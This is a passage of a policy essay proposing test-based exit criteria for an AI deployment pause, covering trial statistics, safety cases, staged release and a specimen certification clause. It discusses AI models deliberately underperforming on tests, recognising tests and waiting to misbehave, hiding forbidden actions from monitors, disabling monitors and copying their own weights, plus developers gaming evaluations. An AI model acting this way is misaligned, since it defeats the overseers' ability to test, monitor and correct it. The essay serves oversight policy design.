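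According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), Zero Energy still had no security staff to respond to an attack, no cloud services and no real users, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. An assessor following GAO's guidance would call this a relevant environment for breaking into a small office network with no security staff, and would ask for another test before drawing conclusions about a bank's network.

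Zero Energy measured how well models attack, but an exit criterion needs to measure how well safeguards hold. The test would therefore often use the same kind of range with the defences turned on. For each item on the list, the table gives conditions that would count as relevant and tests that would be too easy.

| Safeguard | Conditions the test should reproduce | Too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Skilled attackers with money and weeks to spend, working on the complete product | A fixed list of known bad requests |
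| Tests for harmful goals | Long jobs with working tools and chances to cheat, compared with records of real staff use | Asking the model what it would do |
| Monitoring | A model that is trying to hide, during a normal day's volume of alerts | One obvious case at a time |
| Weight protection | An attacker with an employee's access and the best available AI model, facing the real security staff | An outside scan of the company's systems |
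| Incident response | An unannounced drill on the live service | A written plan |

Exit criteria have to specify the attacker's budget, because a safeguard that withstands an attack on a small budget may fail against a larger one. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. If the budget is set in dollars, the same amount buys much more attack effort each year. GPT-6 Astra's median cost for beating Zero Energy was $429, and its successor's was $168, so a test that allows attackers $1 million becomes harder to pass over time.

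A law could therefore specify the kind of attacker, such as a team using the most capable model available on the day of the test. It shouldn't lock in a particular test, and it should make certificates lapse when attackers improve. A certificate that relied on the difficulty of Zero Energy would have provided very little assurance by the evening of 1 December.

### Setting the number of trials

Suppose a safeguard has passed every trial so far. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician who wants 95% confidence looks for the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

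(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. A popular model may answer a billion requests, and a 0.1% failure rate would then mean a million failures.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that would allow in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
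| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Small tests provide little evidence. If a model fails to break into a network in all 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. Browne and Bailey expect a military AI system to need thousands of simulated missions before anyone can have statistical confidence in it. Developers can automate that many trials for a filter that reads single requests, but they can't realistically repeat a test thousands of times if each run takes a skilled team a month.

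A rule that allows no failures would also reject some good safeguards. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, would fail at least once in 3,000 trials about 26% of the time. A fairer rule would require 6,300 trials and allow up to two failures. The good safeguard would then pass 97% of the time, while one right at the 0.1% limit would still pass only 5% of the time.

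Repeated attempts undermine both versions. A developer with a safeguard at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once by luck. The certifier has to count every attempt and restrict how many a developer may make.

### Why determined attackers break the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is independent of the others. Someone attacking a filter learns from each failed attempt and tries something different until an attack works. The filter's failure rate against that attack is then near 100% instead of 0.1%.

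The safeguard trial that Finke describes shows the difference. Hired testers found no complete break in 3,000 hours, but the public found one within five days. If each hour had been an independent trial, the testers' result would have implied at most one complete break per 1,000 hours of effort. The public may well have spent more hours in total than the testers, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But for a widely used product, the important measure is the time until anyone first succeeds, which more people with more varied ideas will usually shorten. Finke points out that even 3,000 hours is less attention than a model gets once it is on the market.

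The trials may also be less independent than they look. If testers write 3,000 requests by rewording 30 basic tricks, they have closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

Random trials are still worth running because they measure how often the product harms people by accident or helps a casual wrongdoer. For determined attackers, a better measure is the cost of the cheapest method that works reliably, as in FAR.AI's leaderboard. A criterion could require that well-paid teams with a stated budget find no such method. Meeting it would show that finding one would probably cost more than the teams spent, but not that none exists. Drafters can set the budget according to who might want the product's help.

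### A limit of 1% a month

Lifland and colleagues suggest setting a limit directly on the outcome people care about, such as a 1% existential risk per month. If the risk were exactly 1% every month, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 11% within a year (1 − 0.99¹²) and 45% within five years (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

The total risk also depends on the number of companies. If five companies each ran a separate 1% risk every month, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 45% after one year. A limit for the whole industry would avoid this, but somebody would have to divide the allowance between competitors. To keep the total risk below 1% over a century, the industry's monthly limit would have to be about 0.0008%.

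An assessor would have to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from assumptions about how one might happen, because nobody can measure it by counting past cases. Under the 3/n rule, it would take 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe to show that the monthly risk was no more than 1%. Even that record would prove little, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, and because AI would change greatly over those 25 years.

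Lifland and colleagues still have a good reason to want the limit. Unlike a cap on computing power, it would reward a company for using safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient. Assessors could get some of this benefit by counting incidents that are common enough to track and would probably precede a catastrophe, such as a model attacking an outside system without permission. A fall in that number would be informative, as long as it didn't come from models getting better at hiding such incidents.

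### What a safety case adds

A safety case links test results to a claim about the world. A developer might claim, for example, that a model will not give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. It would argue that a filter blocks most such requests, a monitor catches most of the rest, and staff close the account before the user has learned enough. Each step needs evidence, and so does the assumption that a trick for getting past the filter won't also work on the monitor. If each layer missed 5% of attempts independently, one in 400 would get past both the filter and the monitor, but if the same tricks beat both, one in 20 would.

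A written argument lets a critic find and attack that assumption, which would never have appeared in the list of test results alone. It can also address dangers that no single test covers.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments for a model's safety into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from inability was the easiest to make until recently, but Zero Energy has largely removed it for cyberattacks. Developers of the most capable models now have to rely on arguments from control and trustworthiness, which depend on monitoring and tests for harmful goals, the weakest items on the list.

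Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years. Companies with a successful product on the market would be tempted to make the same assumption.

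AI companies have also published little that would support a strong case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for its evidence that its checks for misaligned models were sufficient. The company had acknowledged that monitoring might stop working once models could reason in ways nobody could follow, but hadn't explained how it would know when that had happened.

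Westover objects that auditors would end up approving unconvincing safety cases under pressure, which is a good reason not to make their overall verdict the exit criterion. The law could instead require a published safety case and a fixed set of tests for each model. The tests would decide whether the pause ended for that model, and the safety case would help outsiders find what the tests had missed.

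### Requiring every criterion

The model should have to pass every test, because an average would let a good filter make up for weights that could be stolen. Requiring minimums can greatly change a system's rating. *RAIL* (2026) describes case studies in which commercially mature systems, at technology level 9, scored as low as 1 on a scale that sets minimums for areas such as alignment, governance and data.

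If developers must pass every test, good ones will sometimes fail. If a sound product has a 97% chance of passing each of five tests, it has an 86% chance of passing them all. Letting developers try again deals with this better than lowering the standard, provided the certifier counts the attempts.

Five passes also provide fewer than five separate protections, because some of the tests depend on the same thing. IAPS notes that much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming in tests comes from reading the models' written reasoning. Monitors read the same text. If a new model stopped reasoning in readable language, the tests for harmful goals and the monitoring would both get worse. A certifier should therefore ask what each test depends on, and count two tests that rely on the same thing as closer to one.

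### Evidence that only real use can supply

The top readiness level requires successful real-world use, which a deployment pause forbids. Staged release is one way around this. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) defines it as deploying a system in steps, with safety checks before more people get access or capabilities are added.

Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

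A hundred prescriptions without an error would show that the error rate was probably below 3%, and 500 would show that it was below 0.6%. If the AI made a mistake in 1% of cases, the physicians would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients and a 99% chance by the 500th. That level of checking is reasonable for acne cream, where a mistake usually means a rash and a second appointment. A rule for frontier models would also need to set the number of mistakes that would stop the next stage, because reaching the 500th patient doesn't show that the earlier patients were treated well.

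Frontier developers already release some models in stages. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI limits the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests to a smaller group of approved security users, and keeps monitoring them. This produces useful evidence about honest mistakes and unexpected behaviour, but less about misuse, because the company has checked these users and most criminals will wait for the general release.

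Staged release also can't reliably reveal very rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million sessions, a stage with 100,000 users and 30 sessions each would have only a 26% chance of revealing the problem, and only by the catastrophe happening. Staging works best for harms that are small at first and easy to reverse, so developers should have to pass the tests for catastrophic misuse before the first stage begins.

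### A specimen clause

The following illustrative clause, which does not come from any existing law or proposal, would end a national deployment pause one model at a time. The numbers show how exact the wording can be, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

> 1. Scope. A certificate covers one version of a model, with the instructions, tools and safeguards that the certifier tested, running on computers the developer controls. It does not allow the developer to publish the weights. More training, a new tool or a weaker safeguard cancels the certificate.
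>
> 2. Forbidden actions. In this clause, a forbidden action means attacking a system outside the assigned task, using a false identity to deceive a person, disabling a monitor, or copying the model to an unapproved computer.
>
> 3. Tests. The certifier must issue a certificate if the model and its safeguards pass all of these tests:
>
>    (a) Misuse. Three outside teams each have 60 working days and $1 million to attack the complete product. No team finds a method that gets harmful help with more than two of 20 secret tasks. The product also gives harmful help with no more than two of 6,300 secret requests, which the certifier writes after training has ended.
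>
>    (b) Harmful goals. With its filters off, the model takes no forbidden action in 3,000 simulated jobs. The certifier also finds none in 3,000 randomly chosen records of the developer's staff using the model.
>
>    (c) Monitoring. Testers have the model attempt 300 forbidden actions in a sealed copy of the live service, hiding them among a normal day's work. The monitor and the staff who handle its alerts stop every attempt before it takes effect.
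>
>    (d) Weights. An outside team starts with an ordinary employee's access and uses the most capable model it can obtain. It spends 30 working days trying to copy a dummy weights file out of the developer's network, against the developer's usual security staff, and fails.
>
>    (e) Incident response. In three unannounced drills, the developer shuts down every running copy of the model within one hour and gives the certifier complete logs within 24 hours.
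>
> 4. Stages. The developer may release a certified model to 1,000 vetted users, then to 100,000 users, then to anyone. Each of the first two stages lasts at least 30 days and ends when the certifier has reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen sessions from that stage and found no forbidden action and no harmful help.
>
> 5. Certifier. A public agency certifies the results. It chooses the outside teams and pays them from a levy on all developers. A developer that fails may try again after 60 days, against new tasks, at most twice in a year.
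>
> 6. Publication. Within 14 days of each attempt at certification, the agency publishes the result of each test and marks anything it has withheld. The developer publishes a safety case at least 30 days before the first stage, and the agency publishes an answer to any serious danger that a reader identifies.
>
> 7. Changes and waivers. The agency may change a test only after publishing evidence of a new attack, a real failure or a fault in the test. A minister may allow a release without a certificate by signing a public statement that names each test the model has not passed. The waiver ends after 90 days, and the product must carry a warning until then.
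>
> 8. Expiry. A certificate expires after six months, or 60 days after any model first completes a public agency's hardest cyber range, whichever comes first.
>
> 9. Restoring the pause. The developer must withdraw the model within 24 hours if its certificate expires or is cancelled, if somebody steals the weights, or if the model takes a forbidden action against a real person or system. The same applies if anyone demonstrates a method that would make the product fail test (a) and the developer does not block it within 72 hours. An appeal does not delay withdrawal.

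The tests would take about as long as the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes, but they could end in a refusal. GPT-6 Astra would very probably fail test (b), given what it did in AISI's simulations. Fable 5 might pass test (a), but holding out against attacks worth $14,000 is poor evidence that it would hold out against attacks worth $1 million. The expiry rule would already have shortened a certificate issued on 30 September 2026. The certificate would ordinarily have lasted until the end of March, but it would expire on 30 January because Zero Energy fell on 1 December.

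### Testing the clause against known ways of gaming

The law fixes the list of safeguards, so a developer can't leave off a difficult one. A developer that tests one version and releases another, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, would lose the certificate. Secret tasks make it harder to train for the test, and publishing every attempt makes it harder to hide failures. The clause counts only completed tests, not promises to fix something later. A government can still go ahead, but it has to name the tests that the model hasn't passed.

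Opponents of a release would find it difficult to make the criteria stricter without evidence. The agency cannot refuse a model that has passed, because the third paragraph uses the word "must".

A developer could still exploit some gaps. It could call a significant change a bug fix, so the agency would need to inspect changes as well as receive notice of them. It could keep its staff from giving the model risky work, so that the 3,000 staff records look clean. Its security team would be more alert than usual during the 30 days of test (d). The agency could vary the date, but a team of attackers with employee badges is hard to keep secret.

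The expiry rule gives companies a reason to time their submissions for commercial advantage. A company that trained a model capable of beating the hardest range could delay submitting it to keep its own certificate valid, or submit it just after a competitor's product went on sale. The agency could reduce this problem by testing every new frontier model on a fixed timetable, but that would require more testers than now exist.

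Two biologists may also disagree about whether a model's correct but incomplete description of a laboratory method counts as "harmful help". The agency could have experts mark sample answers before the tests begin, and count an answer as harmful if two of three markers say so. That would make the result repeatable, though the markers could all be wrong about what a real attacker needs.

### Where the clause would still fail

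A model that recognises tests and waits for a better opportunity to misbehave could pass test (b). The staff records help only if the model has something to gain by misbehaving during ordinary office work. Test (c) would then be the main protection, but it would show only that the monitor catches a model hiding on testers' instructions. A model hiding for its own reasons may be different, and no test yet shows whether the monitor would catch it.

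The absolute risk would also remain large. A monitor that intercepts all 300 test attempts probably misses no more than 1% of attempts, but a model that made thousands of real attempts could still get past it many times. Where one success would be catastrophic, the clause would be adequate only if the model rarely tried.

The tests would not cover dangers outside the list, such as mass unemployment or a government using AI to spy on its citizens, although Finke would require preparation for catastrophic effects on society before any relaxation. The clause would also do nothing about foreign models, or about older models whose weights anyone can download. It relies on withdrawing a model to end the harm, which works for a chatbot that gives bad advice but not for one that has already helped someone make a virus.

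The clause doesn't restrict what happens inside the company either. During a deployment pause, a developer could still use an uncertified model to build its successor, which is what many people who want a pause fear most. A development pause would need a different clause, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. Finke imagines loosening a cap on training gradually. Each increase could require the largest existing model to pass tests like these, and allow the next training run to use perhaps twice as much computing power. Even a doubling could be too much if models of that size sometimes gained dangerous abilities that their predecessors had shown no sign of.
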